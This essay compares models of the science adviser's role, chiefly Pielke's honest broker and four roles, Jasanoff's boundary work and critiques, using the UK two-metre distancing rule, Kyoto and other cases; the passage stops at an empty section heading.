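# Honest broker, issue advocate and boundary work as models of the science adviser's role

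## What science advisers do and why their role is disputed

A science adviser is a person or committee that brings scientific knowledge to people in government who have a decision to make, but has no power to make that decision. Science advisers include a prime minister's chief scientist, who may see the prime minister every day, and a professor who spends one morning answering a parliamentary committee's questions.

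People disagree about what advisers should do with what they know. Some think advisers should only report findings. Others want them to answer officials' questions, lay out the available options, or argue openly for the policy they believe the evidence supports. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI systems cause or enable harm on a very large scale, through misuse or loss of human control. The question is pressing for advice on this risk because governments have to decide how to guard against such harm before it has happened, and many of the people who know the systems best work for the companies that build them.

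### Who gives the advice

Some advisers are individuals who work inside government. In Britain, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser advises the prime minister and the cabinet. Patrick Vallance, who held the post from 2018 to 2023, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the job was "primarily about providing science advice to policy makers" (*Core decision-making and political governance*, 2025). Most departments also have their own chief scientific adviser. Under the Government Office for Science's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their officials*, these advisers also challenge their departments, checking that the evidence they use is robust and relevant. The Chief Medical Officer for England has a similar role in medicine and public health.

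Standing committees bring in outsiders, who meet for years on one subject, such as pesticides or the safety of medicines. The United States has so many that Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to govern them. The act is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (2024). Membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view, and neither the official who appoints a committee nor any special interest may inappropriately influence its advice. Congress excluded committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates from the act. These are commissioned panels. An agency pays for a study, and the panel writes its report and disbands. Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is a panel that the government convenes in a crisis.

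Scientists also serve as expert witnesses. Currey and Clark (2009), in *Roger A. Pielke, Jr., The honest broker*, count testimony before legislatures and courts among the ordinary ways scientists take part in policy. A witness has less control than a committee member because somebody else picks the questions.

### Advising and deciding

In the 1972 act, Congress limited advisory committees to an "advisory only" function and left decisions to the official or agency involved. Under the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), independent advisers should likewise respect the government's democratic mandate to decide and recognise that science is only part of the evidence it must consider.

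Governments may reject advice, but they are expected to explain why. Under the British principles, independent advisers may make their advice public even when it appears to conflict with government policy, and ministers who depart from it should give their reasons. The US president must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction within a year of a presidential advisory committee's public report.

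The usual justification is that policy decisions involve matters on which scientists have no special authority. According to the OECD's *Scientific Advice for Policy Making*, scientific evidence is rarely the only consideration, and many interests may need balancing while the science is uncertain. One submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) said that striking that balance in a pandemic is the job of elected politicians, and that neither SAGE nor the chief scientific adviser should tell them what to do.

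A science adviser can also be responsible for policy. Michael McBride, the Chief Medical Officer for Northern Ireland, advised ministers during the pandemic and was also responsible for public health policy in the health department. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that it was almost like trying to "wear two hats", but maintained that his professional advice was independent. The Inquiry found it difficult to see how anyone could have separated the two roles in practice.

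### The two-metre rule

In the spring of 2020 the British government asked people to stay two metres apart where possible. On 27 May the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told a committee of MPs that the guidance was based on advice from SAGE. Two days later Greg Clark, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Johnson that SAGE's paper did not seem to establish the need for two metres rather than 1.5 (*The scientific evidence for social distancing guidelines*, Clark 2020). By one simple calculation in that paper, the concentration of droplets was about 90% lower at 1.5 metres than at five centimetres, and 93% lower at two metres. Germany and Australia recommended 1.5 metres, and the World Health Organization recommended one.

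On 4 June a SAGE working group recommended keeping the two-metre rule. Its best estimate was that the risk at one metre was between 2 and 10 times the risk at two. That same month a second panel reviewed the rule. The senior civil servant in the prime minister's office led it, and its members included the chief scientific adviser, the Chief Medical Officer and the Treasury's chief economic adviser. The UK government's *Review of two metre social distancing guidance* (2020), which gives the panel's findings, repeats the working group's estimate. The panel also considered industry bodies' estimates that hospitality businesses could make only 30% of their former revenue at two metres, against 60–75% at one metre. It judged that precautions such as face coverings and better ventilation could make one metre broadly equivalent to two, but admitted that nobody could quantify this precisely. It recommended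 allowing one metre with precautions where two was not viable, and on 23 June Johnson announced the change for England.

Two groups of advisers made different recommendations from the same estimate, and neither had made an arithmetic mistake. "Between 2 and 10 times" is a relative risk, a ratio, so the number of infections it implies depends on how common the infection is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of meeting infects 1 person in 10,000 at two metres and between 2 and 10 at one metre. If the virus becomes a tenth as common and the risk falls in proportion, the figure for one metre drops to between 0.2 and 1 in 10,000. Science could supply real figures for all of this, but better measurements of droplets can't settle whether reopening a restaurant justifies the remaining extra infections.

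The SAGE group's own recommendation had the same gap. As Greg Clark acknowledged in the letter, risk keeps falling with distance, so three metres would be safer than two. Anyone who recommends two metres has therefore judged, perhaps without noticing, that the extra safety of a third metre is not worth the trouble.

The basic difficulty of science advice is that findings do not by themselves settle what to do, yet officials seldom ask for findings alone. The question "How far apart should people stand?" is partly about physics and partly about how much risk to accept in exchange for fewer limits on ordinary life. An adviser can answer the whole question, which means taking a position on that trade-off, or answer only the physics, which leaves the official without the number they asked for.

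### The linear model

Many people would see no difficulty here because they hold some version of the linear model, in which science first establishes the facts and policy then follows from them. The political scientist Roger Pielke encountered the model in a letter from a climate scientist, who argued that debates in science can change the science, which can change public opinion, which can change policy. In *The Linear Model of Science and Decision Making*, Pielke (2010) drew this as a chain of arrows and observed that the opposing camps in the climate debate both believed in it. In *Economic Science and Public Policy*, Smith dates the model's popularity to 1945, when the engineer Vannevar Bush published a landmark report on American science.

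The linear model survives partly because some of it is true. Almost everyone agrees that it is better to find things out before acting, and to that extent "we are all subscribers to the linear model", as a reviewer of Pielke's work wrote in American Scientist (2008).

Scientific evidence can seem to dictate policy when everyone wants the same thing. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, her statement as chair of the Covid-19 Inquiry, Baroness Hallett said ministers were advised in mid-March 2020 that, without drastic action, exponential growth would probably cause an unconscionable loss of life. She concluded that no government acting on its duty to preserve life could ignore that advice, and that by then ministers had no choice but to lock down. The decision depended on that duty as well as the evidence, but the duty went unnoticed because nobody involved disputed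 it. When people weigh lives against livelihoods differently, as they did over the two-metre rule, the same kind of evidence no longer settles the matter.

Other, less flattering reasons are that the model gives scientists a good deal of authority, asking only that they keep clear of politics, and helps protect politicians from blame. British ministers repeatedly said they were "following the science", which, in Hallett's judgement, gave the false impression that they were deciding solely on SAGE's advice. Some of the experts received abuse and threats as a result.

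Pielke objects that the model is false as a description. American opinion on climate change stayed fairly stable through three presidencies and four reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, while campaigners on both sides fought over the research. Pielke argues that the fighting instead politicised the science, and a growing number of people came to think that scientists had exaggerated. This evidence, from one country and one unusually bitter issue, counts against the idea that winning a scientific argument moves the public, but much less strongly against the modest claim that officials should learn the facts before they choose.

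### Three tests of advice

Science advisers need to do more than be right and be believed. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) looked at cases where science did and did not reach decision makers, including American water management, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. It concluded that advice has to be salient and legitimate as well as credible.

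Credibility is whether an audience accepts the advice as scientifically sound. Few ministers can check that themselves, so they go by signs such as who took part and whether outside interests seem to have shaped the result. Relevance, which Cash and colleagues call salience, is whether the advice bears on a choice somebody faces and arrives in time to inform it. A farmer deciding when to plant needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a scientific survey meant for the parties to a UN convention, because its questions were of little interest to them. Legitimacy is whether those affected see the process as fair and believe it considered their concerns. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries asked why so few of their scientists were involved, a complaint about legitimacy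 that applied however good the research was.

All three are judgements that particular audiences make, so the same report can pass with one audience and fail with another. In the working paper, Cash and colleagues write that advice is effective only if it reaches a sufficient level on all three. The journal version, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), makes the weaker claim that efforts are "more likely" to succeed when they raise all three together. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because the evidence consists of case studies, more than 30 of them by the count in *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on communication in volcanic crises. Case studies can show that a pattern recurs, but they cannot measure how much of one quality an adviser must give up to gain some of another.

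The two-metre rule illustrates the most useful part of the framework, which is that advisers have to give something up. SAGE's working group had concentrated on how the virus spreads. That protected its credibility, but the group offered little on pubs and wages, which Johnson also had to consider. The second panel, which included an economist, addressed the decision Johnson had to make. It was more relevant, but critics at once questioned whether its work was science. Susan Michie, who sat on a SAGE subgroup for behavioural science, called the episode "science following policy", as Rimmer reported in *Covid-19*, a news story for the medical journal *The BMJ*. Independent SAGE (2020), an unofficial group that the former chief scientific adviser David King had set up, accused the government of circumventing SAGE. The government's two most senior scientific and medical advisers had sat on the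 new panel, but that did not satisfy these critics. Azeem Majeed, a professor of public health at Imperial College London, however, welcomed the easing while urging people to stay vigilant.

Legitimacy was also an issue. Independent SAGE warned that workers with weak contracts would struggle to insist on protection if employers could bring people closer together. The panel acknowledged that the effects would fall unevenly, on young and low-skilled workers if businesses stayed shut and on groups with higher death rates, such as older people, if infections rose. Inviting people from those groups to join the panel would probably have made the process look fairer, but by Cash and colleagues' reasoning it would also have given critics another reason to say that interests had tainted the science. Michie and King both asked the government to publish its evidence, and doing so promptly might have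 improved both credibility and legitimacy somewhat.

### Two books on the adviser's role

Two books have shaped most of the argument since. In *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) mainly makes recommendations. He sorts what scientists do in policy debates into four roles and urges them to act more often as honest brokers, who set out a wider range of options and leave the choice to others. The publisher describes the book as offering scientists a range of roles "rather than prescribing" one, but the reviewer in *American Scientist* easily identified which role Pielke preferred.

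*The Fifth Branch* (1990), by Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, mainly describes how expert committees worked at two American regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration, but it also argues for reforming their procedures. Its central finding, which Jasanoff restates in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, is that no boundary between science and policy exists in advance. Advisers and officials draw it as they give and take advice, an activity known as boundary work. Something like that happened to the two-metre rule. In May Johnson presented the distance as a matter for SAGE, but by the end of June it had become a matter for a civil servant, an economist and two government scientists, although the estimate of the risk had not changed.

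## Pielke's four roles and his case for the honest broker

Pielke describes four roles that scientists can take in policy, and the scientists who advised on the two-metre rule could have taken any of them when the prime minister questioned them about it. A pure scientist would have published work on droplets and left him to find it. A science arbiter would have answered whatever he asked about particular distances. An issue advocate would have told him to keep the rule, as the advisers did. An honest broker of policy alternatives would have set out one metre, one and a half and two, with the likely infections and lost trade for each. Pielke treats all four roles as ideal types, so an actual adviser only comes closer to one than to another.

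### Two views of science and two of democracy

Pielke gets the four roles by combining two disagreements, the first of which is about science. On the linear model, scientists need not think much about how anyone will use their findings. People who hold what Pielke calls the stakeholder model think that research for policy is never quite free of values and that its users should have some influence over how scientists produce it.

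The other disagreement is about democracy. Pielke names its two sides after James Madison, the fourth US president, and the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. In Madison's view, politics is a contest between interest groups, and an expert who joins in does so on behalf of one of them. In Schattschneider's view, the public cannot draw up policies but can choose between them, so democracy works when somebody offers it clear alternatives. Schattschneider left that job to competing leaders and organisations in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). Pielke gives experts a share of it, which is a larger change than it seems, because rival parties and campaigns may produce the alternatives without experts' help.

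Pielke lays the two disagreements out as a matrix:

| | Linear model of science | Stakeholder model of science |
|---|---|---|
| **Madison: interest groups compete** | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| **Schattschneider: the public chooses among options** | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

A scientist who accepts both the linear model and Madison's view of politics has no reason to get involved in decisions. Research adds to a common reservoir of knowledge, and interest groups take what they like from it. A scientist who accepts the linear model and Schattschneider's view of politics also deals only in facts, but should give decision makers some help with their choice. This scientist acts as an arbiter, ready to answer their factual questions.

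An expert who gives up the linear model no longer believes that experts can stay out of politics and rely on the facts to shape policy. If politics is a contest of interests, the expert naturally picks a side and uses their knowledge to support it, as the issue advocate does. If politics is a public choosing between alternatives, the expert can help decision makers work out what the alternatives are and what each would lead to, then let them choose. *Devaluing Science* (Adler, 2007) quotes the book's definition of the honest broker as someone who tries to "expand (or at least clarify)" the scope of choice, so that decision makers can narrow it according to their own preferences and values.

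In the book's first chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, Pielke illustrates the roles with a visitor who asks a local where to have dinner. The pure scientist hands over a copy of the US government's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, which is sound but not much help in finding dinner. The arbiter answers the visitor's questions, as a hotel concierge would. The advocate sends the visitor to one particular restaurant. In a 2015 talk reported by The Working Waterfront, a Maine newspaper, Pielke added that this invites the suspicion that the local owns stock in the restaurant or has a nephew who works there. The broker gives the visitor a list of restaurants, perhaps sorted by location and cuisine.

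The restaurant story makes the honest broker's role look a little better than it is, because policy options are rarely like restaurants. A town has a fixed number of restaurants, somebody has already listed them, and a bad dinner hurts only the person who chose it.

### Choosing a role

The matrix sorts advisers by what they believe. Pielke uses a different pair of questions to work out which role suits a given issue. *Pielke's Perspective* (Pielke, 2015), a collection of his magazine columns, gives them in the same order as the flow chart in the book. The adviser first asks whether people broadly share the values at stake and whether the scientific uncertainty is low. If both are true, an adviser with a connection to a particular decision should act as a science arbiter, and one without should act as a pure scientist. If either is false, the adviser has to be an issue advocate if he or she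 wants to narrow the range of choice, and an honest broker if not.

The two schemes roughly fit together. The first question is in effect whether the linear model is true of the issue, so the answer determines the column of the matrix. The answer to the second determines the row. This is an odd way to choose a row, because being connected to a decision is different from wanting to narrow it, and neither is a theory of democracy.

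Pielke applies the test to two invented cases in *Values*, the book's fourth chapter. Both involve the same group of about fifty people and the question "What should we do?" In the first, they are sitting in an auditorium when someone shouts that a tornado is coming, and they have to decide whether to go down to the basement. In the second, they have to decide whether their community should permit abortion.

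In the economist David Pannell's version of the tornado case (*Tornado politics and abortion politics*, Pannell Discussions, 2007), the basement is fairly safe. A proper shelter some distance away is completely safe, but anybody the tornado catches on the road will probably die. To use invented numbers, suppose the tornado is certain to hit the building, and the chance of survival is 90% in the basement, 100% in the shelter and 20% in the open. If *q* is the probability that the tornado catches people on the way to the shelter, their chance of surviving the journey is (1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*, or 1 − 0.8*q*, which is higher than 90% only when *q* is below 12.5%. Everybody in the room wants to live, so a meteorologist who can say that *q* is about 5% has effectively made the decision without expressing any preference.

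The same arithmetic explains why Pielke needs low uncertainty as well as shared values. Suppose the meteorologist can say only that *q* is between 5% and 30%. The threshold now falls inside that range, so people who want exactly the same thing can reasonably disagree about whether to run for the shelter.

For abortion there is no *q*. Facts about fetal development or the safety of a procedure may inform the argument, but according to Pannell Discussions, one side is likely to use them to strengthen a position it already holds. Pielke similarly contrasts tornado politics, in which people want all the information so they can evaluate the alternatives, with abortion politics, in which they want the information that helps justify a view they already have. He doesn't think either kind is better, because the issues are different. By his test, a doctor who is asked about abortion could campaign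 for a particular law, or could show legislators the laws that various countries have tried and the results of each. Answering factual questions would be harmless but would not help the legislators much.

The two-metre rule belongs with abortion on both counts, because people disagreed about the trade-off and the risk estimate had a wide range.

Pielke is not entirely consistent about how demanding the first question is. The flow chart requires low uncertainty, but the 2007 column on the book requires only that uncertainty be "manageable (if not reducible)", which would let many more issues pass. A larger gap is that the test doesn't help an adviser decide whether to want to advocate or to broker. By Pielke's own account, most political issues fail the first question, and the choice between the two roles then depends on what the expert wants, so the case for the honest broker has to come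 from somewhere else.

### Stealth advocates and the Kyoto Protocol

Pielke's case for the honest broker comes mostly from what he thinks happens when there are too few brokers. If people are arguing about values but everyone believes that policy follows from facts, the way to win is to prevail in the argument about the science. Advocates therefore have a reason to present themselves as pure scientists or arbiters. Pielke calls those who do so stealth issue advocates, a phrase that *When Scientists Politicize Science* (Pielke 2006) credits to Robert Lackey of the Environmental Protection Agency. He defines stealth issue advocacy as any attempt to narrow the options while claiming to offer only science or technical guidance. It can be unintentional. SAGE's working group, with its unstated judgement about a third metre, came close to meeting the definition, apparently in good faith.

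Some of Pielke's evidence concerns advisers' financial ties. In 2005 an advisory panel of the US Food and Drug Administration voted on whether the painkillers Bextra and Vioxx should be on the market. Ten of its 32 members had consulted for the drugs' makers in recent years, and they voted 9 to 1 in favour of each drug. The other members voted 12 to 8 against Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx, so the ten members' votes produced majorities in favour of 17 to 13 and 17 to 15. Pielke takes this as pretty clear evidence that the ties affected the votes. It is suggestive, but companies presumably also hire consultants who already think well of their products.

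Most of it, though, is about climate change. When a 2003 paper argued that the twentieth-century climate was not exceptional, Pielke noticed that many scientists' opinions of its quality matched their opinions of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty under which rich countries agreed to cut emissions. He gives a couple of telling examples but no count. His argument is stronger when he discusses the row over *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, a book in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg claimed that environmental problems were less severe than campaigners said. Scientists attacked Lomborg's science fiercely, as if policy depended on it, but settling the science would not have settled the policy on either forests or climate. Lomborg and his critics agreed about what to do about forests despite disagreeing about the science, and they disagreed about Kyoto despite largely agreeing about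 climate science.

In June 2005, shortly before a G8 summit, eleven national science academies wrote to world leaders to urge specific action on climate change. Pielke thought this was a mistake. Governments ask an academy for a report, rather than a drug company or an environmental group, because they trust it not to shape the science to an agenda, and he thought the academies were weakening that trust. He also found it unclear to whom a publicly funded academy would answer for a political position. Finally, he thought the policy they backed was a poor one. The existing approach to cutting emissions had achieved little in more than a decade, and by calling for more of it the academies missed a chance to suggest something new.

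That last complaint is strange coming from a champion of honest brokers. Whether Kyoto was failing depends on what one hoped it would do, and Pielke argued for his own view on the matter. He could reply that he was objecting to how few options were on offer, not to any particular option. But an adviser usually decides that there are too few options by judging that none of them is good enough.

Pielke's argument about experts' silence is stronger. In the early 2000s the IPCC projected that the world would warm by between 1.4 and 5.8 °C by 2100. Explaining what this means, such as how scientists define a global average, is a different task from explaining its significance for a country choosing between a carbon tax, new sea walls and research into cheaper solar power. The IPCC aimed to be relevant to policy but neutral about it, and in Pielke's view it left the second task undone. Officials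 still needed an answer, so they got it from campaigners and lobbyists. On this argument, experts who keep strictly to the facts do not keep politics out of science, because they leave interpretation to people who have taken a side.

New options can also end a stalemate. While some scientists argued for or against regulating chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, others were inventing substitutes. Once industry had substitutes to sell, it became readier to accept regulation. Pielke asks readers to imagine that those chemists had spent their time on the regulation debate instead. The example supports the value of new options better than the value of advice, because the chemists made something new, which an advisory committee doesn't do when it adds an option to a list. Companies might also not have looked so hard for substitutes if nobody had been campaigning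 to ban chlorofluorocarbons.

### Committees and the Office of Technology Assessment

Pielke does not expect many individuals to manage all this. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, an introduction to the framework for readers of his newsletter, he explains that experts differ about what the science shows, each has biases, and hardly anyone knows everything that bears on a policy. He concludes that committees do both arbitration and brokering best, preferably as authoritative bodies with good connections to policy makers. His book looks to institutions like the National Academies, where people with various scientific and political outlooks work on the same question. *Model 7*, a Swiss guide for researchers from naturalsciences.ch, goes further and describes brokering as something stakeholders do together.

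*Honest broker* (2009), a blog review, identifies the Office of Technology Assessment as the model Pielke had in mind. The US Congress set up the office in 1972 to study technologies on its behalf. A board of senators and representatives, half from each party, oversaw the work, and staff from different disciplines wrote the reports with the help of outside panels. The reports typically ended with policy options and the arguments for and against each, and the office left recommendations to the members of Congress. Congress had asked for this kind of advice, which fits Pielke's definition of brokering almost exactly.

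Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, after Republicans had won control. In Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, an interview on the office's history, the interviewer mentions that the management writer Peter Drucker predicted a fiasco when the office was first proposed. The interviewee is unsure what Drucker had in mind, but says a highly partisan environment arguably did prove fatal in the end. The interviewee still considers the office to have been a fairly useful resource over its 23 years. Both judgements seem right, and they are awkward for Pielke in different ways. The office's history shows that an institution can broker options for a divided legislature for a long time, but also that this work wins few defenders, since no party loses an advocate of its own when such a body closes.

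### What Pielke has changed since

In later restatements, Pielke keeps the four roles but weighs them differently, and he makes the stealth advocate an official fifth category. He now says the pure scientist might not really exist, because funders expect results that matter to somebody. The exception is perhaps a brief moment when a new graduate student finds someone to pay for pure curiosity.

Pielke has come to view the science arbiter more favourably. In 2007 he quoted Jasanoff's view that the idea of advisers sticking to purely scientific questions was fundamentally misconceived, and he used the same quotation as a "reality check" in *Scientific Integrity and Political Conflict* (2012), his slides for a talk in Berlin. But in *It Is Really Important for Experts to Know When They Are Helping* (2022), an interview with the European federation of academies ALLEA, he cited vaccine approval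 committees, which have clear mandates, plenty of experience and little publicity, as an example of advice that works. He said much the same in a podcast from the University of Colorado Boulder (2023). The two positions are compatible if a good mandate keeps the political part of the question away from the committee, but the Bextra vote came from a committee of just this kind.

He is also more relaxed about open advocacy. In the book's closing chapter, Pielke (2007) had already granted issue advocates "a noble role in any democracy", though he warned that they were crowding out everybody else. More recently, in *The Most Important Questions for Scientists to Ask About Advocacy*, he called it trivial to ask whether scientists should advocate, since of course they should, and said the real questions are why, how and with what consequences. He tells students he doesn't care which role they choose,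 as long as it isn't stealth advocacy. He still wants more institutions for brokering, because he thinks advocates will turn up without encouragement.

Pielke later gave the honest broker a more modest role. In the book, the broker tries to expand the scope of choice, or at least clarify it. In his newsletter, the broker wants "to clarify, or sometimes to expand" it, and Pielke adds that brokers may be unnecessary when advocacy groups together already cover the options. This role is easier to defend, because some of the sharpest criticism of the book was about expanding the scope of choice.

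### Jasanoff's objections

Sheila Jasanoff made that criticism in *Speaking Honestly to Power* (2008), her review of the book in American Scientist. She agreed with Pielke that the linear model was in trouble and also wanted more honest brokers, but she thought the book's map of science and politics was too simple to guide anyone.

Jasanoff's first objection is that new knowledge moves the line between tornado politics and abortion politics. Knowledge now constrains many choices that people once regarded as matters of values or lifestyle. Driving a large car was a matter of private taste until climate science linked it to harm. Reprogramming ordinary cells might end the dispute over embryonic stem cells by making the embryos unnecessary. Jasanoff also cites racial discrimination, whose supposed factual basis biology has refuted. This is the weakest of her examples, since most people would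 think discrimination wrong whatever biologists had found.

Pielke could accept nearly all of this, and his account of the ozone layer suggests he already did, since there too a technical advance changed the politics. An adviser would just have to apply the test again whenever the knowledge changes. But the parties often disagree about whether an issue is still a dispute about values or has become one that the facts should decide, so an adviser who announces the answer has taken a side. A climate scientist in 2007 who said "this is a tornado" and a coal company that said "this is a question of how we want to live" were each claiming that the decision belonged to people like them. Pielke's test assumes that such claims have already been settled, while Jasanoff's studies of regulatory committees are largely about how advisers and officials settle them.

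The second objection is that experts sometimes serve the public better by narrowing the choice. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock reported on research on human embryos, which some people wanted to ban and others wanted to leave to the scientists. The committee proposed letting researchers experiment on embryos up to 14 days old, under state regulation, and Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990. Jasanoff argues that when a conflict over values has reached deadlock, experts can take some of the politics out of it by negotiating a consensus grounded in knowledge, which benefits both science and the public.

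It is a strong example, although it doesn't support only one side. Warnock's committee, whose members were not all scientists, recommended a policy, so by Pielke's definitions it acted as an issue advocate. It did so openly, which he doesn't object to. But before it could recommend the 14-day limit, it had to introduce the limit as an option, when most of the argument had been about whether to allow embryo research at all. Pielke wants brokers to add options that nobody has seriously considered. The case does weaken the idea that an adviser must choose between widening and narrowing the options. The committee widened them and then narrowed them, and it is hard to believe that Parliament would have been better off with a neutral table of possible limits at 7, 14, 21 and 28 days.

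Jasanoff thought the scientists had a better case on Kyoto than Pielke allowed. She argued that a treaty is only the formal start of cooperation, and that it keeps governments talking and its terms can change considerably over time. Supporting Kyoto in the 1990s could simply mean preferring imperfect talks to none. In a later column, Pielke still maintained that technology, not targets, reduces emissions, and he praised Japan for refusing to join a second round of what he called a charade. Events since then partly support both views. The talks that Kyoto kept going led to the 2015 Paris Agreement, which nearly every country joined but which dropped Kyoto's binding national targets.

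The remaining objection is more fundamental and concerns what is wrong with the linear model. According to Jasanoff, scholars of science complained that scientists take for granted values built into their research, in what they choose to measure and which methods they trust, and so shield those choices from debate. (Philosophers make a related point under the name of inductive risk, about how much evidence a scientist should demand before accepting a claim.) These scholars never claimed, she says, that science should not constrain policy. If the scholars' complaint is right, a broker could present every policy option fairly and still mislead, because the figures for each option came from a single way of doing the science. Jasanoff therefore wants advisers to be honest brokers of *scientific* alternatives, who disclose how little they know and how uncertain they are. For the two-metre rule,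 this would have meant explaining which assumptions make one metre twice as risky as two metres, and which make it ten times as risky.

Some of the best support for this comes from Pielke's own experience. In 1997 he joined a team that investigated a disastrous flood at Grand Forks, North Dakota. Two months ahead, the National Weather Service had forecast that the river would crest at 49 feet, a record by a few inches. Residents remembered that the previous record flood had done little damage and were not much alarmed. The town built its levees to 51 feet, and the water reached 54. This was a clear case of tornado politics, since everyone wanted the same outcome. The single-number forecast still did harm, and a range might have prompted the town to build higher levees.

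But decision makers often want the single number. In his Berlin slides, Pielke quotes a local mayor from the same flood as saying "I want one number." He also quotes the Danish prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, who told a gathering of climate scientists in 2009 that he needed fixed targets and certain figures, and "not too many considerations on uncertainty and risk". An adviser who follows Jasanoff will disappoint such people. That may be useful, but they may also find another adviser.

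### Who picks the options, and who wants them

Other critics doubted that anyone could fill the role. In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Bruce Smith called a broker with no interests, agenda or prior values "a unicorn". He added that if a broad committee is the cure for bias, the IPCC already was one, yet Pielke had accused it of stealth advocacy. Pielke replies that the word "honest" has distracted people, and that he is asking for a commitment to set out the possibilities, which someone with opinions can keep. He objected to the IPCC's instructions more than its membership, because governments had not asked it to compare policies. Smith also tells a story that is harder to answer. At a meeting in Washington in 2003, he asked two senior congressional staff members, one from each party, whom they turned to most for scientific advice.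 Each named a favourite lobbyist, who knew the subject, answered promptly, covered both sides, and would be ruined if caught giving them bad information. Two people are a small sample, but they were the kind of people an honest broker hopes to serve, and they felt they were already getting that service from advocates.

A more basic problem is that somebody has to select the options. *Finding the balance between science and values in public engagement*, a post on a University of British Columbia blog, explains the attraction of Pielke's idea. Choosing in advance which policies to present involves value judgements, so the broker presents all of them and lets the decision makers narrow them down. That may work for restaurants, but it would not have worked for the two-metre rule. Three possible distances, each with or without face coverings, make six possible rules. If the government can set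 separate rules for pubs, shops, schools and offices, there are 6 × 6 × 6 × 6, or 1,296, possible packages, even without considering ventilation or opening hours. No minister will read 1,296 options. An adviser who cuts them to four has made most of the decision, and one who does so while claiming only to lay out the possibilities begins to look like a stealth advocate. Even a travel website, Pielke's favourite example of a broker, has to choose which hotel to list first.

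In *Cartography of Pathways* (2015), the economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch accept that facts and values are entangled and that no list of options is neutral. They propose that experts instead map several whole pathways, each with its goal, the means of reaching it and the practical consequences of those means, including side effects. Experts from different disciplines would draw the map with people who disagree about the goals, so that it would include a pathway for each of the main political outlooks.

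The idea behind it comes from the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that people learn what their goals are worth by finding out what achieving them involves. Suppose a government wants to keep warming below 2 °C, and the map shows that one route needs so much farmland for energy crops that food becomes more expensive for the poor. Some supporters will look for another route to 2 °C, and some may decide they want a different target. Pielke's broker, by contrast, serves decision makers who already have preferences and values and use them to narrow the options. Edenhofer and Kowarsch expect the values to change as well, which seems closer to how people behave when they first learn what a goal would require.

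This improves on the restaurant list because the selection happens in the open and opponents take part, but someone still decides who counts as a stakeholder, where the map ends, and which model is used to work out the consequences. The process also takes years. A large assessment of climate policy can take that long, but the panel that reviewed the two-metre rule had to report within the month. A sceptic might draw the opposite conclusion and give up on neutrality, as 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* does, adopting an ideal from the political scientist Charles Lindblom.

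Adler, a law professor who otherwise liked the book, pointed out that Pielke writes as if scientists choose to politicise science, when legislators often make it nearly inevitable. Under the US Clean Air Act, once the Environmental Protection Agency found that a pollutant endangered health, it had to regulate in the ways the act prescribed. In the 1970s this forced the agency to work on lead from smelters, although everybody knew that cars were the greater threat. When a scientific finding triggers a policy automatically, an honest broker has no options to offer, and anyone who cares about the policy will fight over the finding.

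Officials may also have already made up their minds. Pielke describes a research project called ADAM, on which the European Union spent €18 million between 2006 and 2009 to support its climate policy. In January 2008 the researchers held a workshop to show policy makers a variety of options, but hardly anyone was interested. The European Commission had published its own climate plan two days earlier, and its officials now needed material to defend it. They later asked the project to concentrate on the lowest emission targets, and the researchers did so. Pielke cites the sociologist Robert Merton, who described this predicament in the 1940s: advisers who join the bureaucracy may lose the freedom to explore options they think important, while those who stay outside may lack the resources to explore them properly and have no one to listen. Pielke recommends keeping a variety of advisers at different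 distances from power and having politicians commit beforehand to hearing things they would rather not. He admits that this would test even the most public-spirited politicians.

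## The case for answering only questions of fact

An honest broker has to choose which policies to present to a minister, and critics have doubted that anyone could do this neutrally. Scientists can avoid the problem by acting as Pielke's pure scientist or science arbiter, neither of whom presents policies. Many scientists think these are the only proper roles for them, and they have better reasons than wanting to stay out of trouble.

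One reason is democratic accountability, since voters can remove a minister who cares too much about restaurants and too little about infections, but they can't remove a professor of epidemiology. *In defence of the value free ideal*, by the philosopher Gregor Betz (2013), argues that scientists should keep moral and political values out of the justification of their findings, so that legitimate institutions rather than a handful of experts set a society's goals. This matters most when the values are hard to see. A minister can ignore an open recommendation, but one who relies on a risk estimate that already contains somebody's view of how cautious to be gives away part of the decision without knowing it.

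Another reason is that scientists' special expertise is in facts. A toxicologist knows more than most people about what a solvent does to the liver, but has no special standing to say how much liver disease is worth tolerating for cheap paint. Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist, made a similar point in his 1972 paper *Science and Trans-Science* by quoting a newspaper writer who asked, "If all questions are political, why not leave them all to the politicians?" Susan Solomon, who co-chaired the scientific part of the IPCC's 2007 report, declined to say what anyone should do about its findings. Alvarez's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate* reports that Solomon called that a choice for society and thought that "science can best serve society by refraining from going beyond its expertise". The British climate researcher Tamsin Edwards adds that audiences routinely ignore a scientist's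 warning that a statement is only an opinion. If so, it is hard for an adviser to switch between speaking as a scientist and speaking as a citizen.

Finally, people who disagree about a policy can still agree on the facts. Two members of parliament can both accept SAGE's estimate of the risk at one metre and vote in opposite ways. Accepting it narrows their disagreement to the part that voters can judge. But this works only if both trust whoever supplied the estimate, which gives that person a reason to say nothing about how to vote.

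### Assessing risk and managing it

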